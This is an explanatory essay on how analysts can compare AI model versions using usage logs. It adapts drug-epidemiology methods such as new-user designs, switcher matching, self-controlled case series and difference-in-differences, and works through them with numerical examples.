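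Anthropic checked whether the choice of model could explain a related difference, in how much users leave to Claude's judgement. On a five-point scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet. The product therefore seems to matter more than the model here. A company's log normally records the product, so an analyst can compare models within each product.

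### When software chooses the model

Often the product chooses the version for the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model that answered most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests from the user, such as "think hard about this".

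As in the earlier router example, this makes the reasoning model look worse than it is. To remove the bias, Frauen and colleagues would estimate the average result if every query had gone to one model and the average if every query had gone to the other. The router also complicates comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI describes the GPT-5 reasoning model as the successor to o3, which ChatGPT users had picked from a menu. A raw comparison of the two models would therefore also compare questions that people chose to send to o3 with questions that a program judged to be complex.

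It is easier to find out why a router chose a model than why a person did, because the router's inputs are all data, which the company can store with the router's decision next to each answer. However, a router that follows a strict rule leaves no overlap between models. If it sends every question above some level of complexity to the reasoning model, the log has no answers to those questions from the fast model. Sending a small random share of requests to the other model would fix this.

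GPT-5's router also changed over time as OpenAI kept training it on signals that included users switching models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness. The same question could therefore go to different models in different months, so the log would need to record the router version. This training can also reverse the bias. If a router learns to send a model the requests it handles well, that model will look better than it would on random requests.

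Software also picks the model when users reach a usage limit. Once ChatGPT users reached the limit on a GPT-5 model, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller "mini" version of that model. The mini models' traffic therefore came disproportionately from heavy users, who may make these models look worse by bringing harder tasks or better by writing better prompts.

A usage limit depends on how much a person has used the service, not on how hard their next question is. Comparing the same person's last few requests before the limit with their first few after it, on the same day, would remove many of the differences between users. Some would remain because some people will stop when they see that they have reached the limit, or save their important questions for later. The analyst would need a log that records when each user reached the limit.

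### Early adopters, loyal users and defaults

People who try a new version on its first day are unlikely to be typical. The March Economic Index found that long-standing Claude users bring more work tasks and have more successful conversations, even on the same kinds of task. This is only a hint, because people who joined Claude early are not necessarily those who adopt each new version early. If the same people are quick to switch, their skill will make a new version look better in its first weeks, while their harder tasks will make it look worse. A log can show when an account was opened and when it first used the new version, but skill and curiosity are harder to observe.

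Other people stay with an old model after its successor arrives, perhaps because they are attached to it. These users had the least reason to leave. Drug researchers call a similar effect "depletion of susceptibles". Moride and colleagues explain that long-term users of an anti-inflammatory drug tend to have a lower risk of bleeding from it, because those it harmed have already stopped taking it. Similarly, an old version will tend to look better among its remaining users than it did among everyone who once used it.

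For sycophancy, attachment could have the opposite effect. If some people keep an old model because they enjoy its praise, and use it to talk about their relationships, its log would contain more of the conversations in which sycophancy is common. Comparing the logs would then exaggerate the new model's improvement. Random assignment avoids this problem. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. Loyalty to GPT-4o can't explain those differences, because users didn't choose which model they got. A log may show that someone selected an old model by hand, but it won't show whether the reason was affection, caution or a script that nobody had updated.

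Many people never change default settings. Most Claude Code users, for example, kept the medium effort default in spring 2026, as the previous section described. When a company makes a new version the default, people who keep the default all switch at once, whatever they are working on. This removes much of the bias from personal choice, but the records for the two versions then come from different dates.

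After the default changes, the users who override it are an unusual minority. If they switch to a stronger model for hard tasks, the default will look better than it should. Users don't always stay with the default, though. Sonnet was the default on Claude.ai in February 2026, yet about half of the use on paid accounts went to Opus.

### Reasons that the log does not contain

Two developers might both type "fix this failing test". One has looked at the code and expects a five-minute repair. The other has spent a day on the problem and expects it to be hard, so she picks the newer version. The log records the same prompt for both, but not how hard each developer expected the task to be. That expectation affected the second developer's choice of version, and it probably also predicts whether the agent will fail.

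The table uses two invented cases to show why a larger log would not help. In each, users run 10,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and the log does not record each task's difficulty.

| | Case 1: users send most hard tasks to B | Case 2: users ignore difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, as a share of A's tasks | 20% | 50% |
| Hard tasks, as a share of B's tasks | 80% | 50% |
| A's failure rate, easy and hard tasks | 2% and 10% | 1.6% and 5.6% |
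| B's failure rate, easy and hard tasks | 1% and 8% | 2.6% and 10.6% |
| Failures in A's log | 180 of 5,000 (3.6%) | 180 of 5,000 (3.6%) |
| Failures in B's log | 330 of 5,000 (6.6%) | 330 of 5,000 (6.6%) |
| Effect of giving every task to B instead of A | 1.5 points fewer failures | 3 points more failures |

The two logs are identical, yet B is better in the first case and worse in the second. With 10,000 tasks, the analyst would estimate that B raises the failure rate by 3 points, give or take 0.9. With a million tasks, the margin would shrink to about 0.09, but the estimate would still have the wrong sign in the first case. Statisticians say that the effect is not identified, meaning that more than one answer fits the data, no matter how much data there is.

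More information about each task would help. If users had marked each task as easy or hard before choosing a version, the analyst could compare the versions separately on easy and hard tasks, and in the first case would find that B is better at both. The request and the earlier conversation may supply some of this information. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to correct for a router's choices. The prompt and context are less likely to be enough for a person's choices, since a person can act on information that was never entered into the computer.

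Drug researchers, too, can adjust only for what their records contain. Moride and colleagues had no records of smoking, alcohol use or the condition each painkiller was meant to treat. Catalog of Bias describes a study that found one type of heart drug, ARBs, more effective than another, ACE inhibitors. The researchers had matched patients on a propensity score, the probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, estimated from the records. But they may have matched people who took an ACE inhibitor just after a heart attack with people who took an ARB for high blood pressure. Using a second statistical method offers little protection against this problem. In the 2004 painkiller study, adjusting through a propensity score and adjusting for each risk factor directly gave similar results, but both relied on recorded risk factors.

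Companies could at least record how each version was selected. In *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) ask drug researchers to describe how their treatment records are created, and to discuss confounding by indication where it could explain a result. An extra column in an AI log could show whether the user chose the version or whether a default, a router or a usage limit determined it.

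That column would also allow a useful check. Catalog of Bias describes a study of acid-reducing drugs and cancer of the oesophagus that grouped patients by their reason for taking the drug. Some reasons are linked to a higher risk of this cancer, some to a lower risk and some to neither. The drug's users had more cancer in all three groups, which makes it less likely that the reasons explained the difference. An analyst could likewise compare two versions separately among people who chose their version, people who kept a default and people who were switched by a limit. If the new version did worse in every group, a single hidden reason such as expected difficulty would be a less convincing explanation, unless it affected all the groups in the same direction.

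## Who should be compared with whom, and from what moment?

When the log doesn't record why users chose a model version, an analyst can't adjust for those reasons but can choose a comparison in which they matter less. Drug researchers choose their comparison before they adjust for anything, by asking which other treatment the same patients could well have received and when each patient started.

Their standard method is the active-comparator, new-user design. An active comparator is another treatment for the same purpose, and a new user is someone who has just started one of the two. The steps below follow Lund, Richardson and Stürmer (2015), in *The Active Comparator, New User Study Design in Pharmacoepidemiology*:

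1. Choose a comparator that doctors prescribe to similar patients for the same illness.
2. Require a washout period, often 6 to 12 months, in which the patient had insurance cover but used neither drug.
3. Start the clock at the first prescription after the washout.
4. Take the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines only from records made before that date.
5. Count outcomes from that date on, in the same way for both groups.

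The more easily one drug can replace the other, the less a doctor's choice between them reveals about the patient. Even a loosely matched comparator can help. Lund and colleagues describe a study of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and deaths among people aged 65 and over. The estimate changed a lot when the researchers replaced non-users with people starting a glaucoma medicine as the comparison group. People who start any preventive medicine are usually in touch with a doctor and not so frail that prevention seems pointless.

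A study of insulin glargine and cancer followed these steps, except that it started follow-up at the second prescription. The researchers compared people starting glargine with people starting NPH insulin, the second most prescribed long-acting kind. They set the washout at 19 months: one month for a typical supply to run out, six for late refills, and twelve with neither drug. Obesity was a likely confounder, but insurance records are a poor source of data on weight. In two outside groups of patients whose weight was on record, people starting the two insulins had almost identical body mass indexes, so the choice of comparator had probably balanced a confounder the researchers couldn't measure. They found no sign of extra cancer with glargine, though few patients stayed on their first insulin for more than two years, which is short for a study of cancer.

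### Why established users mislead

Ray (2003) named the new-user design in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*. He compares established users of a drug to patients who have survived an operation. A study that recruited surgical patients as they left hospital would miss everyone who died on the operating table.

His invented example concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. Women in their first year of use have 10 cases of serious heart disease per 1,000 a year, those in later years of use have 2, and non-users have 4. During a four-year study, 1,000 women start hormones each year. Another 10,000 have already taken them for more than a year when the study begins.

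| | Years of use observed | Cases | Cases per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, first year | 4,000 | 40 | 10 |
| New users, later years | 6,000 | 12 | 2 |
| All new users | 10,000 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Established users | 40,000 | 80 | 2 |
| New and established users | 50,000 | 132 | 2.6 |

Hormones appear to raise the risk by 30% from the non-users' rate of 4 if the study includes only new users, and to lower it by a third if it includes all users. Recording how long each established user had been taking hormones would not correct this bias, because the women who fell ill in their first year and stopped taking them would still be missing from the study.

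The average for new users, 5.2, is higher than the non-users' 4 because many new users had only just started hormones when the study ended. In this example, a woman who starts hormones and continues for four years has the same total risk as a non-user, 16 in 1,000 (10 + 2 + 2 + 2, compared with 4 × 4). A new-user study can give the risk at each point after starting, but the analyst still has to say which period matters.

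Comparing two drugs can still mislead if one of them is newer. Women on third-generation contraceptive pills seemed to have more blood clots than women on older pills. Clots are most common soon after starting the pill, and the women on the newer pills had started more recently, which may explain the excess. Similarly, if people make more mistakes in their first fortnight with any model version, a version released last week will look worse than one its users have had for months.

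Established users also tend to be people who stick with things. In several trials, patients who took their placebo reliably had a 30–60% lower risk of dying from cardiovascular disease than patients who didn't, although a placebo doesn't protect the heart. Ray imagines a drug that 10,000 people start each year, half of whom stop taking it within the year. In the drug's fifth year, a study that includes established users would contain 25,000 reliable takers and 5,000 unreliable ones, while a study of only that year's new users would contain 5,000 of each.

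Confounders are best measured just before treatment begins, when the treatment can't have changed them yet. For example, hormone therapy improves women's cholesterol, but women who choose it may have had better cholesterol already. Adjusting for cholesterol measured during treatment removes part of the drug's effect from the estimate, while not adjusting at all leaves the comparison distorted by the healthier women. Adjusting for cholesterol measured just before the first dose avoids both problems. The same applies to prompt length in an AI log. Users may write longer prompts because version B needs more explanation, so only prompts written before a user's first session with B are safe to adjust for.

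### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The real history of hormone therapy resembles Ray's example. Observational studies had suggested a 40–50% lower risk of coronary heart disease in women who took hormones, but a trial, the Women's Health Initiative, contradicted them. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) gives the trial's final heart results. Among 16,608 women who took hormones or a placebo, the rate of new cases was 24% higher with hormones (a hazard ratio of 1.24).

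The harm was concentrated at the start. In the first year there were 42 cases with hormones and 23 with placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.81. The ratio stayed between 1.25 and 1.45 in years two to five and was 0.70 from year six. Manson and colleagues warn against reading the last figure as evidence of protection, partly because the most susceptible women on hormones may already have had their heart attacks. Even in a randomised trial, such people leave the comparison over time, but the trial includes their early events.

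Many women in the large observational studies had been taking hormones for some time when follow-up began. *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed one of those studies, the Nurses' Health Study, as a sequence of trials, each comparing eligible women who started hormones with eligible women who didn't.

| | Early hazard ratio (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for whole follow-up (95% interval) |
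|---|---|---|
| Earlier observational studies | | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | 1.81 in year one (1.09–3.01) | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| 2008 reanalysis of the Nurses' Health Study | 1.42 in the first two years (0.92–2.20) | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |

The apparent protection disappeared in the reanalysis, and there were weak signs of early harm. Hernán and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap between the reanalysis and the trial could largely reflect differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. In the reanalysis, the ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The trial showed a similar pattern, but chance could explain the difference between the groups in either study.

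Researchers disagree about how much of the original error came from established users. Hernán gives them "a key role". Ray thought the error probably arose largely because healthier women chose hormones. He cites a review of the better studies, in which hormones no longer seemed to protect against non-fatal heart disease after adjustment for education and social class. The reanalysis supports Hernán's view, since it used an existing study and had no active comparator to make the groups more alike. But its intervals are wide, and the researchers already knew the trial's results.

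### Time in which nothing can go wrong

An analyst who starts follow-up at the right moment can still bias the comparison by using later events to assign people to groups. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a study that counts people as aspirin users only if they fill three prescriptions. If that takes at least a year, nobody in the aspirin group can have died in the first year. This period, which epidemiologists call immortal time, makes aspirin appear to prevent deaths even if it has no effect.

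The same mistake can happen with accounts. Suppose 1,000 people start version A and another 1,000 start version B on the same day. The version makes no difference to who leaves, and 100 people in each group cancel at the end of each week for four weeks. The analyst counts people as "real" users of B only if they used it in at least three different weeks.

| How the analyst defines the groups | Cancelled, version A | Cancelled, version B |
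|---|---|---|
| By the version each person started | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| B needs three weeks of use; others dropped | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| B needs three weeks of use; others counted under A | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

The 200 people who left B in the first two weeks couldn't meet the definition. Dropping them makes B look better, and counting them under A widens the gap further. Requiring three weeks of use for both versions would make the rates equal again in this example, but it would hide any real difference in how many people left in the first two weeks.

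Definitions like this come naturally to people who work with product data, where "active user" often means someone who came back. As with eligibility, it is safest to use only what was known at time zero.

### Two versions offered for the same jobs

The design is easiest to apply to AI logs when a company offers two versions side by side. For example, a first-time user might choose between versions A and B from one menu, at the same price and for the same kinds of work.

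| Part of the design | Drug records | AI logs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A drug for the same illness | A version offered for the same jobs |
| Washout | Neither drug for 6 to 12 months | No earlier session with either version |
| Time zero | First prescription | First session with A or B |
| Covariates | Medical history before that date | Plan, product, country and any use of other versions before that session |
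| Follow-up | From the first prescription | From the first session, including people who later leave or switch |

A small, cheap model is a poor comparator for a large one if people choose them for different work. For drug studies, Lund and colleagues suggest checking whether the people starting each drug are similar on everything the records contain. If no recorded characteristic strongly predicts which drug people start, it is more plausible that no unrecorded one does either. An analyst could run the same check on the first requests sent to each model version.

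AI usage logs can identify first use more reliably than medical records. Drug researchers can rarely see a patient's whole history, so they use a washout, which means assuming that a patient with no prescription for a year is a new user. A company's own log can go back to the day it released a version, so it can show exactly when each account first used it. The log still can't show what a person did under a second account or through another company's service.

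The logs are also worse because a new account has almost no history, while a patient usually has a medical history from before the first prescription. The analyst has the sign-up details and perhaps the first request. No answer can have influenced that request, since the person wrote it before seeing any, but someone who has picked the stronger version may already be asking for something harder.

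Starting follow-up at first use also means starting it when the reason for choosing is most recent. Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola (2021), in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, describe a study in which men on diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of non-users. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less. Doctors were giving two of the drugs for the swelling that comes with terminal cancer. Without those two drugs, the ratio fell to 1.25.

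Similarly, a developer's first session with version B may be a second attempt at a task that version A has just failed. Siltari and colleagues suggest excluding the start of treatment, when this distortion is probably greatest, but that would also exclude the early harms Ray wanted to catch. An analyst of AI logs could instead exclude only those first sessions that repeat an earlier task, and report the results with and without them.

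### Most users of a new version are upgraders

A strict washout works badly for the most common comparison, between a version and its successor. Most people who use version B in its first month were using version A the month before, and the washout removes all of them.

Drug researchers have the same problem when a new drug replaces an old one. In *Prevalent New-User Cohort Designs for Comparative Drug Effect Studies*, Suissa, Dell'Aniello and Moodie (2016) wanted to compare GLP-1 analogues, a newer type of diabetes drug, with the older sulfonylureas. British records contained 6,196 users of the newer drugs, but nearly three quarters had taken a sulfonylurea before. A study limited to people new to both types would have included only 1,633 of them.

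The few accounts that pass the washout in an AI log are probably unusual. Some belong to beginners, perhaps drawn in by news of the launch, and others to people who had given up on the product and came back to see whether it had improved. The comparison group may be even more unusual. Once B is the default, hardly anyone starts on A, and those who do may be following an old tutorial or running a script that specifies the old version.

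A longer break from version A doesn't necessarily make someone comparable to a new user. Ray accepts past users of a drug if the washout, a period without the drug, returns them to roughly the state of a first-time patient, but he notes that some effects may be irreversible. A model user's habits can also survive a long break. For example, someone who wrote a page of standing instructions to stop version A from giving up early will probably still have that page in the project folder three months later, and version B will read it.

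Most customers already use A and want to know what will happen if they move to B, a question that a strict new-user study doesn't address. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues point out that a study of switching has to include existing users, and recommend estimating the effects of starting and of switching separately where possible, because the two may differ.

### Matching people who switch with people who stay

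Suissa and colleagues propose the prevalent new-user design for this situation. It keeps people who switch to the new drug and compares each with someone who had used the old drug to the same extent and stayed on it.

For each switcher, the analyst first forms an exposure set of everyone who was taking the old drug at the same point in their treatment. That point is measured either by the time since their first prescription (within a month, say) or by the number of prescriptions so far. If a patient switches after ten prescriptions of the old drug, the set consists of patients receiving a corresponding prescription of it.

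The analyst then uses each patient's condition and treatment up to that point to estimate their probability of switching then, called a time-dependent propensity score. The same patient may be unlikely to switch in March and likely to in June. The switcher's match is the member of the set with the closest score. If the switcher's score lies outside the range of the set, there is no overlap and no fair match. Follow-up starts on the day of the switch for the switcher and on the corresponding prescription date for the match.

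In a hypothetical upgrade from version A to version B, the exposure set might include accounts that used either version on 3 June and had 35 to 45 earlier sessions.

| Account | Earlier sessions with A | Abandoned tasks in last 20 sessions | Version used on 3 June | Estimated chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 41 | 5 | B, for the first time | 12% |
| Stayer 1 | 43 | 1 | A | 3% |
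| Stayer 2 | 39 | 5 | A | 11% |
| Stayer 3 | 36 | 2 | A | 5% |

Stayer 2 is the match. Stayer 1 is just as close in number of sessions, but version A had been working well for that person, so they had less reason to switch. The analyst would compare the switcher's sessions with Stayer 2's from 3 June onward, then do the same for every other switcher.

The order of matching can bias a comparison. Suissa and colleagues describe a study of cancer that compared users of the diabetes drug metformin with non-users. If a non-user already had cancer on the matching date, the researchers skipped that person but kept them available for other matches. If that person was then matched on an earlier date, the cancer fell within the follow-up and counted as an outcome, which made the non-users look less healthy. The same mistake could occur with stayers in a study of each account's first serious failure.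 Matching in date order and permanently dropping anyone found ineligible on their matching date avoids this problem.

With this design, Suissa and colleagues found that the rate of heart failure was 27% lower on the newer diabetes drugs (hazard ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.57 to 0.93). They could include all or most of the new drug's users. However, including more patients doesn't correct for reasons for switching that the database doesn't record. Stayer 2 in the table had as many recent failures as the switcher, but only the switcher moved to B that day. If the switcher moved because of a harder task, B will still look worse than it is.

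Her and colleagues advise separating people who move directly from one drug to the other from people who take a break first, because the two groups may have stopped for different reasons. They also warn that the records may cover switchers more closely than stayers, since a patient who changes drugs has just seen a doctor. One remedy is to include only stayers with a recent visit. In AI logs, the equivalent is to require a session with A on or near the day of the switch, as the exposure set above does. Otherwise the stayers would include people who had mostly stopped using A and had few chances to record a failure.

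Upgrades also happen much faster than changes of medication. Many stayers will move to B within weeks. The analyst can stop following them at that point, but those who remain on A will increasingly be people for whom it works. Lund and colleagues call this informative censoring, and correcting for it requires good records of what makes people leave. If the company withdraws A, the analyst has no stayers to match.

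### Comparing people with themselves

Another way to deal with differences between people is to compare each person's time on one version with the same person's time on the other. Drug-safety researchers make this kind of comparison with the self-controlled case series. They include only people who had the outcome at least once, and test whether their events cluster in the periods when they were taking the drug.

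The method works because anything constant about a person cancels out. Let φ be one user's own rate of failures per week on version A, and let R be the factor by which version B multiplies it. If the user spends *a* weeks on A and *b* weeks on B, the expected share of failures that fall in the B weeks is:

φRb / (φa + φRb) = Rb / (a + Rb)

Someone who spends ten weeks on A and five on B should have a third of their failures in the B weeks if the version makes no difference, and half if B doubles the failure rate. These fractions are the same for a careless beginner and an expert, so the analyst doesn't need to measure skill, occupation or temperament, as long as these don't change over the fifteen weeks.

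Comparing people with themselves doesn't remove the effects of things that change over time. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* (Schultze, Brown and colleagues, 2024) examined whether fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. An infection can lead to both the prescription and the uveitis, so patients may have more uveitis around the time they take any antibiotic. To account for this, the study ran the same analysis for cephalosporins, antibiotics with similar uses. In the first month, the rate ratio was 1.13 for fluoroquinolones and 1.16 for cephalosporins, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.97. The small increase after fluoroquinolones was therefore probably due to the infections.

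Dividing one rate ratio by the other can also mislead, so Schultze and colleagues advise publishing both original ratios. In their study of a group of diabetes drugs and broken bones, the rate ratio was 1.50 for the suspect drugs and 0.70 for the comparator, so the corrected ratio was 2.14. The corrected ratio is higher than 1.50 because there were fewer fractures on the comparator, which could be chance or a real benefit.

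*Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on antibiotics with well-known side effects. Without a comparator, the method detected 73% of the listed side effects in a large American insurance database and correctly cleared 68% of the drug and outcome pairs used as harmless controls. With amoxicillin as the comparator, it correctly cleared 84% of the controls but detected only 45% of the side effects. These figures cover only pairs with enough data, and some of the listed side effects may not be real, but the drop in detection is still large. If the comparator has the same side effect as the drug, dividing one ratio by the other removes that effect from the result.

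For model versions, the correction requires a second group who moved from A to another new version, C, over the same weeks. Suppose failures rise by 30% when people move to B and by 20% when they move to C. The corrected ratio is 1.3 / 1.2, or about 1.08, so most of the rise seems to occur whichever new version people move to. But if B and C share a new fault, its effect will cancel out of the ratio, and the analyst will learn only that B is slightly worse than C.

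### Users who pick a version for each task

A self-controlled comparison suits someone who switches from A to B once, for a reason unrelated to the work. But many people keep both versions and choose between them task by task. Suppose a developer sends 150 easy tasks to A and 50 hard ones to B, and both versions fail on 4% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. A fails 6 times in 150 and B fails 10 times in 50. B's failure rate is five times as high because the developer gave it harder tasks.

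This behaviour also breaks the method's assumptions. The method assumes that an event doesn't affect the chance of later exposure, yet some people switch to B because A failed. Schultze and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by treating the 30 days before each prescription as a separate period, in case uveitis itself changed what doctors prescribed. But when a developer changes version several times a day, nearly all their sessions fall just before or just after a switch. Failures should also be either rare or independent of one another, but an agent that can't fix a bug may fail on it four times in an afternoon. People may also cancel after a bad enough failure, which ends their record early.

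Using C as an active comparator removes the bias only if people send equally hard tasks to B and C. If they think B is the strongest version and save their hardest problems for it, dividing by C's ratio leaves part of the bias.

The analyst can use the weeks before B came out to decide which accounts to exclude. Accounts that already alternated between older versions will probably alternate again, and the analyst can set them aside without knowing how they got on with B. This is safer than keeping only the people who moved to B and never went back, which uses later events to decide who is in the study and removes everyone who returned to A because B worked badly for them.

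## How can the effect of the version be separated from the effect of the date?

Comparing two groups of users can be misleading, even if the groups are alike in every respect, when one group's sessions come from April and the other's from June. When a new model version replaces an old one, the set of sessions after the launch is almost identical to the set that used the new version.

Many other things change around a launch. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, by Tribbia (2026) of Google, lists marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal swings in demand. Publicity brings new customers, who may ask for different things. After a late-August launch, the share of homework questions rises as students return to school, whichever version answers them. Customers may also get more or less for their money. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026,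 it said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models need fewer tokens (the units of text that a model writes), so customers can do more within their usage limits. Someone who used to save their allowance for difficult questions may start sending easy ones too. The failure rate would then fall even if the answers were no better.

### Comparing sessions from the same dates

The most direct way to separate the two effects is to compare only sessions from the same dates, which is called calendar-time matching. In the invented example below, users move gradually from version A to version B over three weeks. Everyone's tasks get harder as exams approach, but the two versions fail equally often in any given week.

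| | Tasks with A | Failures with A | Tasks with B | Failures with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
| Week 2 | 5,000 | 150 (3%) | 5,000 | 150 (3%) |
| Week 3 | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 9,000 | 360 (4%) |
| Total | 15,000 | 370 (2.5%) | 15,000 | 530 (3.5%) |

B's overall failure rate appears about one point higher because most of its tasks come from the hardest week. Comparing the versions within each week and averaging the three differences gives the correct difference of zero.

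The date can also affect which users choose the new version. Programmers might be five times as likely as other people to try B in its first week and no more likely a month later. A propensity score, the estimated probability of getting B, can allow for this if the analyst estimates it separately for each period. Let x stand for what the log recorded about a user beforehand, and t for the period. The two kinds of score are:

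- one score for the whole study: log-odds of getting B = α(t) + β × x
- a separate score for each period: log-odds of getting B = α(t) + β(t) × x

In both, α(t) lets B become more popular over time, but only the second also lets the link between a user's characteristics and the choice of B change over time.

Mack, Glynn and colleagues (2013) tested this approach in *Calendar time-specific propensity scores and comparative effectiveness research*. They compared two chemotherapy drugs, oxaliplatin and the older fluorouracil, in patients aged 65 and over who started treatment for colon cancer between 2003 and 2006. Oxaliplatin's share rose from 8% to 52% of patients between the first and last periods, and the influence of age, income and other illnesses on who received it seemed to change too. They estimated a separate propensity score for each one-year interval, matched patients only within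 that interval, and then combined the pairs. The death rate on oxaliplatin was 0.69 times the rate on fluorouracil with a conventional score adjusted for the year, but 0.75 times with the separate scores, so part of the apparent benefit may have come from changes in who got the drug.

Estimating a separate propensity score for each period doesn't always change the result. *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* divided new users of antipsychotic drugs into three periods around the official 2003 safety warning. With a single score, the matched groups had almost the same overall rate of earlier lung disease, but they differed noticeably within the last period. Matching within periods removed most of that difference and improved balance in 23 of 32 comparisons. But the estimated hazard ratio for heart disease changed only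 from 0.97 to 0.93. The researchers suggest unmeasured confounding may be the reason.

The periods have to be short enough for conditions to stay roughly constant, but long enough to include many users of both versions. Mack and colleagues had only 86 oxaliplatin patients in their first period. A busy AI log could support periods of a week or even a day. *Sequential Cohort Design Applying Propensity Score Matching*, a study of two cholesterol drugs, says the set of characteristics can also differ between periods. This would help when a company starts recording a new field, such as reasoning effort, halfway through a study.

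Both calendar-time matching and period-specific scores need overlap within each period, so neither works if everyone moves from A to B overnight.

Even where the versions overlap, B's users are still new to it, so early results can be unreliable. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes an A/B test of a new feature in a Google tool that designs screens for apps and websites. After nine days, users with the feature seemed to ask for more corrections. Over the full 54 days, the correction rates were almost identical, at 38.05% with the feature and 37.91% without it. An analyst who stopped after nine days would have reported a problem that did not last. The early rise may have been chance or a reaction to something new.

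### What each kind of launch allows

How a company releases a version largely determines which comparisons its log can support. The table lists four release patterns, from most to least useful.

| Launch pattern | Comparison it allows | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout in random order | Users who got B early with users still waiting, on the same dates | The comparison ends when everyone has B |
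| Staged rollout by region or plan | Change in the early group with change in the late group | Events that affect only one group |
| Both versions available, users choose | People who switch with similar people who stay, on the same dates | Unrecorded reasons for switching |
| Overnight replacement | Sessions before with sessions after | Everything else that changed with the date |

A rollout that assigns users at random is an experiment for as long as it lasts. Zhang and colleagues describe software that used a scrambled user ID to sort people into 1,000 buckets. For the first four days, each arm of the test included 1% of users. After that, 100 buckets received the new feature and another 100 served as the control group. A company that releases a version gradually, to limit the damage if something breaks, could add buckets in random order with little extra effort. Its log would need to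 record each user's bucket as well as the version used, so that an analyst could still compare the groups as assigned even if some users switched versions.

Releases staggered by plan are less useful, partly because the gap can be very short. In September 2026, OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Astra to Business and Pro customers one day after its first release, as Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. One day gives little data, and people who pay $100 or $200 a month are unlikely to resemble other users. Two months later, the main paid plans (Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu) all got the new models in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on the same day, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

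### Comparing changes instead of levels

When the groups differ from the start, an analyst can compare how much each group changed. This method, difference-in-differences, needs records of both groups before and after one of them gets the new version. Suppose the shares of tasks that an agent abandons are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers, who use A throughout | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
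| Switchers, who move from A to B | 2.1% | 2.3% | +0.2 points |

The estimated effect of B is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 points. The stayers' rate rose by 0.6 points although they never used B, so something other than B was raising rates. Without the stayers for comparison, the switchers' 0.2-point rise would suggest that B made things slightly worse.

The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without B, the switchers' rate would have risen by the same 0.6 points, to 2.7%. Nobody can observe that rate, but an analyst can at least check whether the two groups' rates moved together in the months before B came out. The predicted rate can also depend on whether the two groups are assumed to rise by the same number of points or by the same percentage. Here the choice makes little difference, because the stayers' rate rose by 30%, and a 30% rise for the switchers would also give about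 2.7%. If the switchers had started at 6%, the same rise in points would give 6.6%, and the same percentage rise would give 7.8%.

The assumption often fails when people choose when to switch. Suppose 1.7% of the switchers' tasks are normally abandoned, and the 2.1% reflects a fortnight of bad luck that made them try B. If they had stayed on version A, their rate would have returned to normal and then risen by 0.6 points, like everyone else's, to 2.3%, which is also their rate with B. In that case B made no difference, and the estimate of −0.4 points reflects only the end of their bad luck. Using a longer earlier period and leaving out the weeks just before each switch would reduce this error.

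The timing of adoption can also create a false effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) reports on simulated data in which using AI made no difference to how much scientists published. A difference-in-differences analysis still showed a spike in output in the month when each group adopted AI, followed by an immediate return to the earlier level. AI logs could produce a similar spike because an account can switch to B only on a day when someone is using the account, so counts of tasks or failures per day will tend to be high on that day even if B changes nothing. The paper avoids the spike by comparing two widely separated periods, but this leaves no comparison group from the same dates, so the estimate could include any general change between 2022 and 2024. With usage logs, an analyst can leave out the days around each switch and still use the accounts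 that did not switch as a comparison group.

A rollout by region avoids most of these problems, because users don't decide when they get the new software. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, by Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), studied such a rollout on the petition site Change.org. Change.org launched an AI drafting tool in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023, and in Australia eleven weeks later. The researchers compared the change in the first three countries with the change in Australia. They left out an earlier 26-week test period because they couldn't tell which users had access to the tool.

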